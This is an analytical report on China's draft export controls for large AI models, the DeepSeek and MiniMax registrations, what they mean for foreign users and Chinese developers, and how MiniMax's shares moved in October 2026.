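These numbers cover only one marketplace, OpenRouter, so "global usage" in the ARY News headline is too strong. TBPN Digest (2026) put OpenRouter at 1 to 2 percent of the world's language-model tokens in February, and noted that open models are overrepresented there because customers of closed models usually go straight to the developer. The rankings also group models by the developer's country, not the user's. People's Daily put China's own use at more than 500 trillion tokens a day, so a week's use of Chinese models on OpenRouter equals about 3 percent of a week's use in China.

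Token share is also a poor measure of spending. If tokens from Chinese models cost a tenth as much as other tokens, 52 percent of the tokens would account for about 10 percent of the spending. Asplund estimated in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* that OpenRouter's revenue per token fell by about 60 percent as Chinese models passed half of its usage in 2026. Dataconomy reported that free promotions, including one by the coding tool Cline, had raised the token volume of MiniMax's M2.5 model. But M2.5 scored 80.2 percent on a standard software engineering test, against 80.8 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, so developers had reasons other than price to use it.

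Downloads are even harder to interpret. People's Daily cited China's industry ministry as saying that Chinese open models had been downloaded more than 10 billion times worldwide. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that Alibaba's Qwen, the world's most downloaded family of open models, had passed one billion downloads. If the largest family had only roughly a tenth of the total, many others would have to be nearly as large, so the two sources probably counted downloads differently. Neither figure measures the number of users, since one company can download the same model hundreds of times as it sets up new servers.

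Even with these reservations, the growth is real, and much of it is due to price. Fortune listed DeepSeek's V4 Flash at $0.14 per million input tokens and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at $5.00. At those prices, a firm that sends ten billion input tokens a month would pay $1,400 for V4 Flash and $50,000 for GPT-5.5. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported in July that companies had already begun moving to cheaper Chinese models before Moonshot's Kimi K3 appeared. An AI investor said much the same in Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Models Gain Ground Overseas as Open Source Challenges US Rivals* on 14 October, two days before the ministries published their draft.

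### People who use an app or an API

The post made its clearest promise to users outside China, saying that the controls did not cover apps, websites or APIs. Someone using DeepSeek's app did not have to file anything or wait for clearance.

The news of the two registrations changed almost nothing for users outside China, because both companies had long been serving them. Neither had been waiting for permission to do so, and neither made anything new available to them on 22 October.

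The promise concerns only export law. Yicai reported in September that DeepSeek was cutting prices by up to 60 percent. On 15 October, the day before the announcement, it reported that DeepSeek's service was down. A price change or an outage can matter more to an API customer than the catalogue does.

The account also could not say what other governments would do. CCTV News's *中国开源大模型海外救场，国产AI何以领跑全球？* (2026) (roughly, "Chinese open models come to the rescue abroad: why does Chinese AI lead the world?"), published in August, cited Elon Musk as saying that Chinese models would keep advancing even if the United States banned them. An American customer might reasonably worry more about such a ban than about anything the commerce ministry had proposed.

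Some people who use a Chinese model through an API never deal with a Chinese company. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, any cloud business can run the model and sell access to it. Before Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3, an analyst named Chan told Scientific American (*China's open AI strategy is changing the race*) that large hosting platforms such as Databricks would probably offer it. Chan called this an "amplifying effect", since the developer gets to use computers that others have paid for.

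Suppose a design firm in Toronto uses DeepSeek-V4-Pro through an American host. The host already has the weights, so the firm's requests don't have to reach China, and a Chinese export rule cannot interrupt them. But the host can offer DeepSeek's next model only if DeepSeek publishes the weights or licenses them to the host. Yuyuan Tantian's assurance about APIs covered Chinese companies serving customers abroad. It did not cover the supply of new models to foreign hosts, which this firm depends on even though it has never downloaded a model.

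### Organisations that already hold the weights

For organisations with a model on their own machines, the important line in the article was that technology already in the public domain is exempt. Even without the exemption, these users would be fairly safe, because Beijing cannot recall files they have already downloaded.

CCTV News said that models are downloaded by banks, government bodies, energy companies and other businesses that build them into their own systems, while those who pay by the token are mostly individuals without the hardware to run them. This oversimplifies, since many businesses also use APIs, but it fits institutions that want to keep private data on site.

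Singapore illustrates both the security and its limits. In late 2025 its national AI programme released SEA-LION V4, a model for South-East Asian languages. According to People's Daily, the programme built it on Alibaba's open Qwen model, which covers 119 languages. Singapore can keep using and improving V4 whatever Beijing decides. But if Alibaba stopped publishing new weights, the programme would have to build a later version on an ageing model, find another supplier, or pay for far more of the training itself.

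Repairs could raise the same problem sooner. A developer may fix a serious fault in a published model by training the model further and publishing new weights, but the exemption would cover only the old weights. If the model is restricted, a bank running the faulty version would have to wait for the developer to register the new weights or, later, to obtain an automatic licence.

Yicai reported in its headlines of 20 October that DeepSeek had released DeepInfer, its internal inference framework, as open source in the week after the announcement. The framework is used to run trained models, so it could help organisations that operate DeepSeek's models themselves. DeepSeek has not said whether DeepInfer was related to its registration.

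### Organisations that need the next model

The third group includes foreign hosts, companies that adapt each new open model, and customers with contracts for a Chinese developer's unpublished weights. They had the most to learn from the news but got the least definite answer.

The article said that open releases would receive licences automatically. The two registrations gave this claim some support by suggesting that the interim procedure could be quick. MiniMax's registration also covered models the company still expected to release, but customers planning around them did not know which models these were or when they would be released.

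Moonshot provided a better test in November, when it published the full weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which People's Daily called the largest open model in the world by parameter count. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, was above the draft's size threshold, so K3.1 Pro presumably was too. If so, Moonshot had to register the model before publishing the weights, and that requirement did not prevent the release. People's Daily did not mention a registration, and the release gives little indication of how long registration takes.

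For foreign users, this release is stronger evidence than anything Yuyuan Tantian wrote in October. About a month after the announcement, a third developer published a model of the kind the draft would control. But the developer released it under the interim registration duty, and no developer had yet used the automatic licence that would replace that duty.

A delay could also matter quickly. The weights for Kimi K3.1 Pro came out about four months after Kimi K3 appeared. An organisation that missed one release would still have a working model, but its competitors could be using a better one within a few months.

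Private contracts are less secure. Hu Qingwen's *国产大模型企业半月「连签三单」，中国 AI 出海正在加速* (2026), published in September on the Chinese technology site Leiphone, reported that MiniMax had signed three partnerships in half a month, in Saudi Arabia, Silicon Valley and Singapore. The Saudi partner was HUMAIN, the AI company of the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. Such partnerships could explain why MiniMax registered overseas licensing as well as open release, though the company has not linked the two.

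If HUMAIN or another partner wanted to run an unpublished restricted model on its own servers, the developer would eventually need an ordinary licence. The lawyer Liu Hongmei was addressing sellers in forecasting that companies' overseas plans would not suffer. A buyer would also want the contract to settle who pays if the ministry refuses after the buyer has built a product around the model.

The article did not discuss technical support either. China's technology trade regulations count technical services as a way of exporting technology. Help with a password or a bill would hardly qualify, but engineers who teach a foreign customer how to retrain a restricted model might be transferring some of the controlled technology. A company that buys a Chinese model because it expects this kind of support has reason to ask the developer, before signing, whether the regulations restrict that help.

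### The post about overseas users

After its article, Yuyuan Tantian claimed on Friday 23 October that internet users abroad were calling for more Chinese open models to follow. Reuters, in the version AsiaOne carried, covered this claim in one sentence. In Tian and Huang's slightly longer paraphrase, Yuyuan Tantian also said that a clear and predictable compliance route would help strengthen the confidence of users worldwide.

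Neither report quotes a user, names a website or says how many people made the request, so the writers may have seen a large discussion among developers or a handful of comments under a news story. The claim is still loosely plausible, because people who run open models regularly ask developers to publish more of them, and the OpenRouter figures suggest that many want Chinese ones.

It is much less likely that many of these people wanted companies to register with the commerce ministry. A developer in Nairobi who asks Moonshot for its newest weights gains nothing new from the registration duty, which Beijing had created only a week earlier. Yuyuan Tantian wrote that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and could release models, and that users wanted more models. This wording made it seem that users wanted other companies to register too.

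The word "follow" also implies that DeepSeek and MiniMax were ahead of other developers. They were the first to register, but many others had reached foreign users long before then. Alibaba's Qwen was already the most downloaded family of open models in the world, and Moonshot had published Kimi K3 in the summer.

State media had used foreign demand in a similar way before the draft appeared. CCTV News reported in August that Chinese companies held the top five places in a July ranking of model use, and treated this as proof that foreign developers had chosen Chinese models in a fully commercial market. It also said that as many as 80 percent of American AI startups used Chinese open models when pitching for money, a figure it attributed to an unnamed American investment firm. The "rescue" in the report's title refers to a security incident at Hugging Face. CCTV said investigators turned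 to a Chinese open model because leading American ones could not handle the malicious code.

In August CCTV attributed this demand to low prices and open weights, which are the developers' work. The October post gave some of the credit to the government's procedure. As Tian and Huang relayed it, the post said the compliance route itself would raise foreign confidence. This presents a new obligation as a service to customers, although the announcement of 16 October caused some of the uncertainty that the route was meant to relieve.

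The point about confidence has some independent support, though not much. An unnamed analyst at a large Chinese brokerage told Tian and Huang that many overseas customers had been holding back because of the compliance risk of Chinese models, and that a working registration process would help win their trust. The analyst did not name any such customer. "Compliance risk" can also cover questions that registration in Beijing doesn't address. Registration helps a hospital in Munich know whether a Chinese company is allowed to supply a model, but not whether European privacy law lets the hospital use it.

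### A safer supplier or a warning?

Some of the first foreign coverage was positive. On 23 October, Hafsa Naeem Baig, writing in the Pakistani newspaper The News International, called the registrations "milestone approvals" that let the companies continue their business overseas. Two days later Stan, writing for a European technology site, repeated Yuyuan Tantian's assurance that AI companies could "continue with their commercialization efforts as usual".

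ChinaTechNews was more guarded on 24 October. It saw little sign that ordinary users would lose access, but said developers now had something new to watch when a model's underlying technology moved abroad. It concluded that Beijing wanted to keep control over how its AI was exported, not to stop its spread. Catherine Thorbecke had made a similar argument in her Straits Times column the day before. By 2 November, China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026) was warning foreign businesses that the proposed controls could affect their access to key technologies.

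These responses came from journalists and business advisers. Reuters, ChinaTechNews and Tian and Huang quoted no foreign developer or customer who had changed plans because of the registrations, and no foreign government appears to have commented publicly on them. The 23 October claim about enthusiasm abroad therefore has no named foreign source to support it. The lack of reaction is not very surprising, since the models that most users relied on worked the same on Friday as on Thursday.

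On a favourable reading, foreign companies were better off with a known procedure than with rumours. Reports over the summer had left them guessing which models Beijing might hold back. By late October they had a draft to read, and they knew that at least one developer had confirmed completing the interim step. American suppliers also carried political risk, as customers of Claude Fable 5 had found when it went offline in June. A company that had downloaded Chinese weights could not lose its model in that way.

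The other reading starts from the fact that, before 16 October, a developer could publish a new model's weights without first registering the export. After that date, officials who wanted more time could ask for it informally before a release. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt and Nong, 2025) had already warned that, although Chinese government support had helped open models succeed, there was "no guarantee it will continue". The October rules gave the government an administrative step it could use to withdraw that support one release at a time.

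Both readings can be right because they apply to different periods. Someone choosing a model for this winter can download Kimi K3.1 Pro and keep it. But a company planning a product for 2029 has to guess how the ministry will use the automatic licence, if the final catalogue keeps it, and the two registrations in October are almost no help with that. Gradient Flow's summer advice to keep a second supplier ready was still sound for such a company.

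## What did the post tell Chinese AI firms and their investors?

In its 22 October article, Yuyuan Tantian in effect told Chinese developers to register and then carry on selling abroad. It wrote that companies could face the new rules calmly and should go on with whatever commercial work they ought to be doing. The duty to register was already six days old. Yuyuan Tantian added reassurance and named two companies that had met the requirement.

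The post probably persuaded readers largely by naming DeepSeek and MiniMax. A manager at a small company may not know what registration involves, but will have heard of DeepSeek. MiniMax was a good example because it badly needs its foreign customers. Securities Times' *上市涨幅归“0”，MINIMAX，自高点大跌88%* (2026) puts MiniMax's revenue for the first half of 2026 at about $120 million, up 283 percent, and its net loss at $358 million. With a loss about three times its revenue, the company can't easily stop selling abroad while its lawyers study a draft.

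But the article left out how many other companies had tried to register. The procedure was easy if only two had filed and both had finished within a week, but not if twenty had filed and only these two had finished. The article's sentence would be true in either case. Officials would also have wanted to help companies like DeepSeek and MiniMax, since any trouble for them would have made headlines abroad.

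### The consultation with industry

The article also supported its message by saying that companies had helped shape the rules. According to Yuyuan Tantian, research institutes, industry associations and leading companies took part in a detailed assessment before the ministries published the draft. This fits the July reports of the commerce ministry's meetings with technology firms. TechNews, a Taiwanese site that relayed the Reuters story, did not name DeepSeek or MiniMax among those present, and Yuyuan Tantian did not say that either had been consulted.

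Liu Jing and Liu Hongmei, the two Dacheng lawyers, gave the article its only first-hand account of these talks. They said the October text reflected many of the concerns and suggestions that companies had raised at the meetings. They did not name a company, describe a particular change or mention any request that officials had turned down. The ministries have not published the earlier draft, so outsiders cannot compare the two versions.

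The lawyers' account still has some value because they put their names to it and other participants could contradict them. But they also had reason to be tactful, since lawyers who advise companies on export rules need to stay on good terms with the officials who write those rules.

In the next sentence, which fits the article's message least well, the writers reported that "they" now cared more about whether clearer operating guidance would follow. In English, "they" could mean the lawyers or the companies, but the Chinese pronouns differ. The writers had just used 她们, the pronoun for a group of women, for the lawyers, and then switched to 他们, which refers to men or a mixed group. The lawyers therefore seem to have been reporting that the companies wanted guidance.

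Companies that had attended the meetings for months still wanted instructions on how to apply the rules, which is hard to reconcile with the writers' claim that numerical thresholds had ended the guesswork. Companies that had not been invited presumably needed the instructions more.

### Two anonymous voices

Most Chinese financial outlets only relayed the news. The STAR Market Daily, a Cailian Press title named after Shanghai's technology exchange, also interviewed two people about it for a report by Tian and Huang on 24 October.

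The first, the chief computer-industry analyst at a large brokerage, argued that the two registrations had made the route abroad clearer for general-purpose open models, even as the state kept strict control of core sensitive technology. This is a reasonable reading of the draft, though the analyst may have been wrong to treat the two categories as separate. A general-purpose open model can also be restricted technology if it is large or capable enough, and it then reaches foreign users through an exemption.

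The second was the startup founder who complained that small firms used to have to guess at the limits. The founder also said DeepSeek and MiniMax had now given the whole industry a compliance model to follow. The founder expected more developers of open models to register and small and medium-sized customers abroad to be more willing to buy.

The founder has a point about the list. Suppose a startup has a 30-billion-parameter model that was trained on public web pages and ranks well below the top ten. Before 16 October, its lawyers could only guess what Beijing might object to. Now they can check the model against published criteria and will probably conclude that it isn't covered.

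The compliance model is harder to use because neither company has published its form, so other firms learned that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the procedure but not how they did it.

Tian and Huang named neither the analyst nor the founder, so readers cannot check whether either had a stake in the matter. MiniMax, for example, was preparing a mainland share sale, and large brokerages earn fees from such sales. The anonymity is not suspicious in itself, because brokerages often restrict what their staff may say to reporters.

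### Where the worry was

Neither interviewee criticised the rules, and Tian and Huang quoted nobody who did. Chinese business media seldom carry open attacks on a ministry's draft, so the lack of criticism is weak evidence of what managers thought. A company with serious objections would more likely have sent them to the ministry privately, as a comment on the draft.

Some of the business press was worried before the draft appeared, but mainly about Washington. On 10 October the technology site DoNews carried Hong Chen's *中国大模型出海，该高兴更该警惕* (2026) (roughly, "Chinese models go abroad: be glad, but be more wary"). Chinese developers had just had a good week. OpenAI had let business customers of its coding tool Codex buy Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3, and Amazon's cloud business had agreed to offer GLM-5.3 and share the revenue with Zhipu. Zhipu's shares rose 7.59 percent on the Amazon news, then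 fell 7.16 percent on 8 October.

Hong called the foreign business a temporary "window of policy tolerance" that could close if foreign regulators tightened their rules. The column cited American restrictions since June and a House-passed bill on the use of controlled computing power through cloud services. It also warned that an American cloud company can replace one Chinese open model with another at almost no cost, because the models are similar in price and performance and use compatible interfaces.

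Registration in Beijing does nothing about either problem. Open release may add to the first, because publishing weights for foreign customers also lets foreign investigators examine them. In November, according to the Taiwanese financial site cnyes, the former OpenAI researcher Will DePue published a study of six Chinese models, including some from DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. He found "hardware fingerprints" in their public weights that matched Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which American rules bar from sale to Chinese buyers.

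Yuyuan Tantian discussed American export policy at length, but only as a contrast to China's. A Chinese company that took "carry on" as general business advice would not have learned from the post that its American sales depended on American decisions.

### Did the post lift MiniMax's shares?

MiniMax's shares closed at HK$187.60 on Friday 23 October, up more than 16 percent, as Zeng Zijian (2026) reported in *港股终迎反弹 恒生科技指数涨超2% MiniMax涨超16%* for National Business Daily. The rise may suggest that investors welcomed the news. Yuyuan Tantian's article had appeared the night before, and MiniMax did not publish its own statement until more than six hours after the market closed, so anyone who bought the shares that day because of the registration was relying on the account's word.

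MiniMax's shares fell heavily in the days before the article, when nobody outside the consultation had seen the draft. On 15 October both MiniMax and Zhipu were down more than 10 percent by early afternoon, according to Eastmoney's *港股大模型股下跌 智谱MINIMAX跌超10%* (2026). In a headline that evening, a Hong Kong outlet blamed the DeepSeek outage for the fall in AI shares.

The ministries published the draft at about 4 p.m. the next day, when regular trading in Hong Kong ends. The exchange was closed on the following Monday, so the first full trading session after that was on Tuesday 20 October. AI shares fell sharply that morning, judging by the headlines listed beside now.com Finance's *【AI泡沫快爆？】MiniMax「人踩人」急瀉逾7% 插穿招股價*. The draft may well have contributed, but MiniMax had also launched a new model, M3.1 Flash, on the Monday night, and Hong Kong shares overall fell for three days in a row.

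MiniMax shares closed at HK$160.70 on Thursday 22 October, down 6.52 percent on the day, according to Caixin's *MiniMax港股破发 市场为何重估AI模型公司？* (2026). That was below the HK$165 at which the company first sold shares in January. The price had reached HK$1,330 in March.

Journalists writing that day gave several explanations for the fall, none of them to do with export controls:

- Caixin pointed to a long wait for a highly capable new model and to a worldwide fall in technology shares.
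- Ifeng's *MiniMax股价跌破IPO发行价，回吐自1月上市以来全部涨幅* (2026) blamed fierce competition, high costs, price cuts by foreign rivals and a new model that had not impressed investors.
- Securities Times described a general loss of appetite for risk, and noted that several recently listed companies had fallen as early investors became free to sell.

If these explanations are right, fear of the draft had not lowered the price much, so relief could not have raised it much either. But such explanations are partly guesswork, and a journalist may easily miss a worry that investors don't mention.

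On Friday morning two outlets gave different reasons for the rise in MiniMax's shares. The Hong Kong Economic Journal linked a gain of nearly 5 percent to the completed registration. China Fund News, which reported a rise of just over 5 percent at the opening, linked it to MiniMax's announcement that it was publishing the weights of M3.1 Flash that day. The publication may have depended on the registration.

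Yuyuan Tantian's article had been online for more than nine hours when trading began, so investors who followed Chinese news could act on it at once. But about two thirds of MiniMax's rise came after early trading. Its shares were up about 5 percent early on, and by 13:36 Yicai reported MiniMax up more than 10 percent and Zhipu up more than 6 percent. JRJ's *港股收评：恒指涨0.69%重回23000点* (2026) recorded closing gains of 16.7 percent for MiniMax and 8.3 percent for Zhipu.

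The wider market recovered during the same hours. Now Finance's *【港股收市】恒指升158點 收復23000關 MiniMax勁彈16%* reports that the Hang Seng Index, the main measure of Hong Kong shares, fell by as much as 130 points in the morning, then closed 158 points higher after a recovery in mainland shares lifted it. The Hang Seng Tech Index gained about 2 percent. Now Finance described the rise in MiniMax and Zhipu as a rebound in recently weak stocks.

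Zhipu offers a rough comparison because it is also a listed Chinese model developer and Yuyuan Tantian did not mention it. Zhipu rose 8.3 percent, half as much as MiniMax. The other half of MiniMax's gain might reflect news about the company itself, including the M3.1 Flash weights as well as the registration. The comparison may also understate the article's effect, since the article's general assurances about exports would have been good news for Zhipu too.

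A rise of this size was also less unusual for MiniMax than it would be for a bank or a telephone company. National Business Daily's *港股“大模型双雄”齐涨，智谱涨超10%，MINIMAX-W涨超4%* (2026) includes headlines reporting that MiniMax's shares rose more than 25 percent on 7 August and more than 10 percent on 21 August. On the morning of 27 October, the day of that report, MiniMax, which the account had named, was up just over 4 percent, while Zhipu, which it had not named, was up more than 10 percent.

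The article probably helped MiniMax's shares on 23 October, most plausibly at the opening, but the size of the effect cannot be determined from the price. Even after the rise, the shares were about 86 percent below their peak. Investors who had sold since March were mostly concerned with whether MiniMax could make money, and the registration did not settle that.

### What MiniMax published the next day

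The release of M3.1 Flash helps to explain why MiniMax said it had registered "recently released" models as well as future ones. Customers could use the model from its launch on 19 October, but MiniMax did not publish the weights until 23 October, and doing so would have been a new export. M3.1 Flash fits the description well, but MiniMax has not confirmed that it was one of the registered models.

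If it was, Yuyuan Tantian was slightly early when it wrote on the night of 22 October that the company had "completed" open release. The registration was done, but this model's weights only became available the next day.

M3.1 Flash is also an odd model to register. According to China Fund News, it has 428 billion parameters and uses 23 billion of them for each token. The total is about a fifth of the draft's size threshold. By the usual rule of thumb (six operations per active parameter per token), MiniMax would have had to train it on roughly 725 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations, far more than developers are known to use. The remaining grounds for registration are the top-ten test, the rules on sensitive training data and the entries for agents. A top-ten rank seems doubtful, though not impossible, given Caixin's remark that MiniMax had gone a long time without a highly capable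 model.

The most likely explanation is caution. If so, other firms would have learned that the registration duty may in practice cover more than the list does, which the article didn't tell them.

### Did other developers follow?

None of the other large developers appears to have announced a registration, but they may have registered without saying so. Developers file with the ministry rather than the public, and MiniMax announced its filing only after a news report named it and its shares jumped. Moonshot had no listed shares in October, and one model's registration would hardly matter to investors in a group as large as Alibaba, so both had less reason to announce one.

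Releases are easier to follow than registrations.

| Model | Developer | Weights published | Relation to the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | Zhipu | Late August | Public before the duty to register began |
| M3.1 Flash | MiniMax | 23 October | Below the size threshold, possibly registered |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | November | Presumably above the size threshold |
| M4 | MiniMax | Not reported with the launch on 3 December | About 2.7 trillion parameters, above the size threshold |

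Zhipu had nothing to register for GLM-5.3 under the new system because it had already released the model on 14 August and opened the weights two weeks later. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026), published on 22 October, gives these dates, citing the American standards agency NIST. The model can easily be mistaken for one that passed through the system because American evaluations of it were in the news when the draft appeared.

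No developer is known to have delayed a model because of the registration duty. The four days between M3.1 Flash's launch and the release of its weights don't show that registration caused a delay, since Zhipu left two weeks between the same steps in August, when there was no paperwork to wait for. Developers often sell access to a model before releasing its weights. Outsiders would struggle to tell a short delay caused by the ministry from an ordinary business decision, unless the company had missed a promised date.

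MiniMax's M4 could become a better test than M3.1 Flash. According to cnyes, the company launched it on 3 December as a model that runs efficiently on Huawei's chips, and MiniMax's shares closed up 19 percent that day. M4 has about 2.7 trillion parameters, well over the draft's limit. It may have been one of the models that the October filing described as "expected to be released", but MiniMax has not said so. If the company publishes the weights, it will have to register the model first or, once the final rules apply, get an automatic licence.

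A new model raised MiniMax's share price that day by slightly more than the registration, the M3.1 Flash weights and a market rebound had together raised it in October.

Zhipu may find it harder to get clearance. NIST found that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 was the most capable open model it had tested for cyber operations, though about four months behind the leading American models. In Anthropic's test of exploiting software flaws, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 of 410 for Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview. Zhipu said the model's cyber abilities had grown faster than it expected in the last stage of training.

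GLM-5.3 is outside the controls because its weights are published, but a successor with stronger hacking skills would not have that protection before release. Zhipu could expect an automatic licence if officials treated the successor as a restricted model, but could not export it at all if they decided it fell under the ban on malicious-code generation. For a company in this position, the boundary between a general model and a hacking tool matters more than any parameter count, and is one of the points on which firms most need guidance.

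### The draft after 15 November

On 2 November 2026, China Briefing still described the controls as proposed. The comment period ended on 15 November. It is unclear how many comments the ministries received, whether they have issued the operating guidance that companies wanted, or when they will publish a final catalogue. The duty to register continues until a revised catalogue takes effect.

The previous revision gives a rough idea of how long this could take. The ministries opened a consultation on 2 January 2025, closed it on 1 February and published the final catalogue about five and a half months later, on 15 July. At the same pace, the new catalogue would appear around the end of April 2027. The ministries might move faster this time because the subject is more urgent to them, or more slowly because companies have a lot to argue about in 40 new entries across three industries.

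A long wait would be more of a problem for the firms than for the ministries, which already receive notice of planned exports through registration. Developers have to plan next year's models without knowing which thresholds will remain, and they can begin a large training run months before anyone outside the company hears of the model. MiniMax or Zhipu may therefore start training a model under the October draft and finish under different rules.
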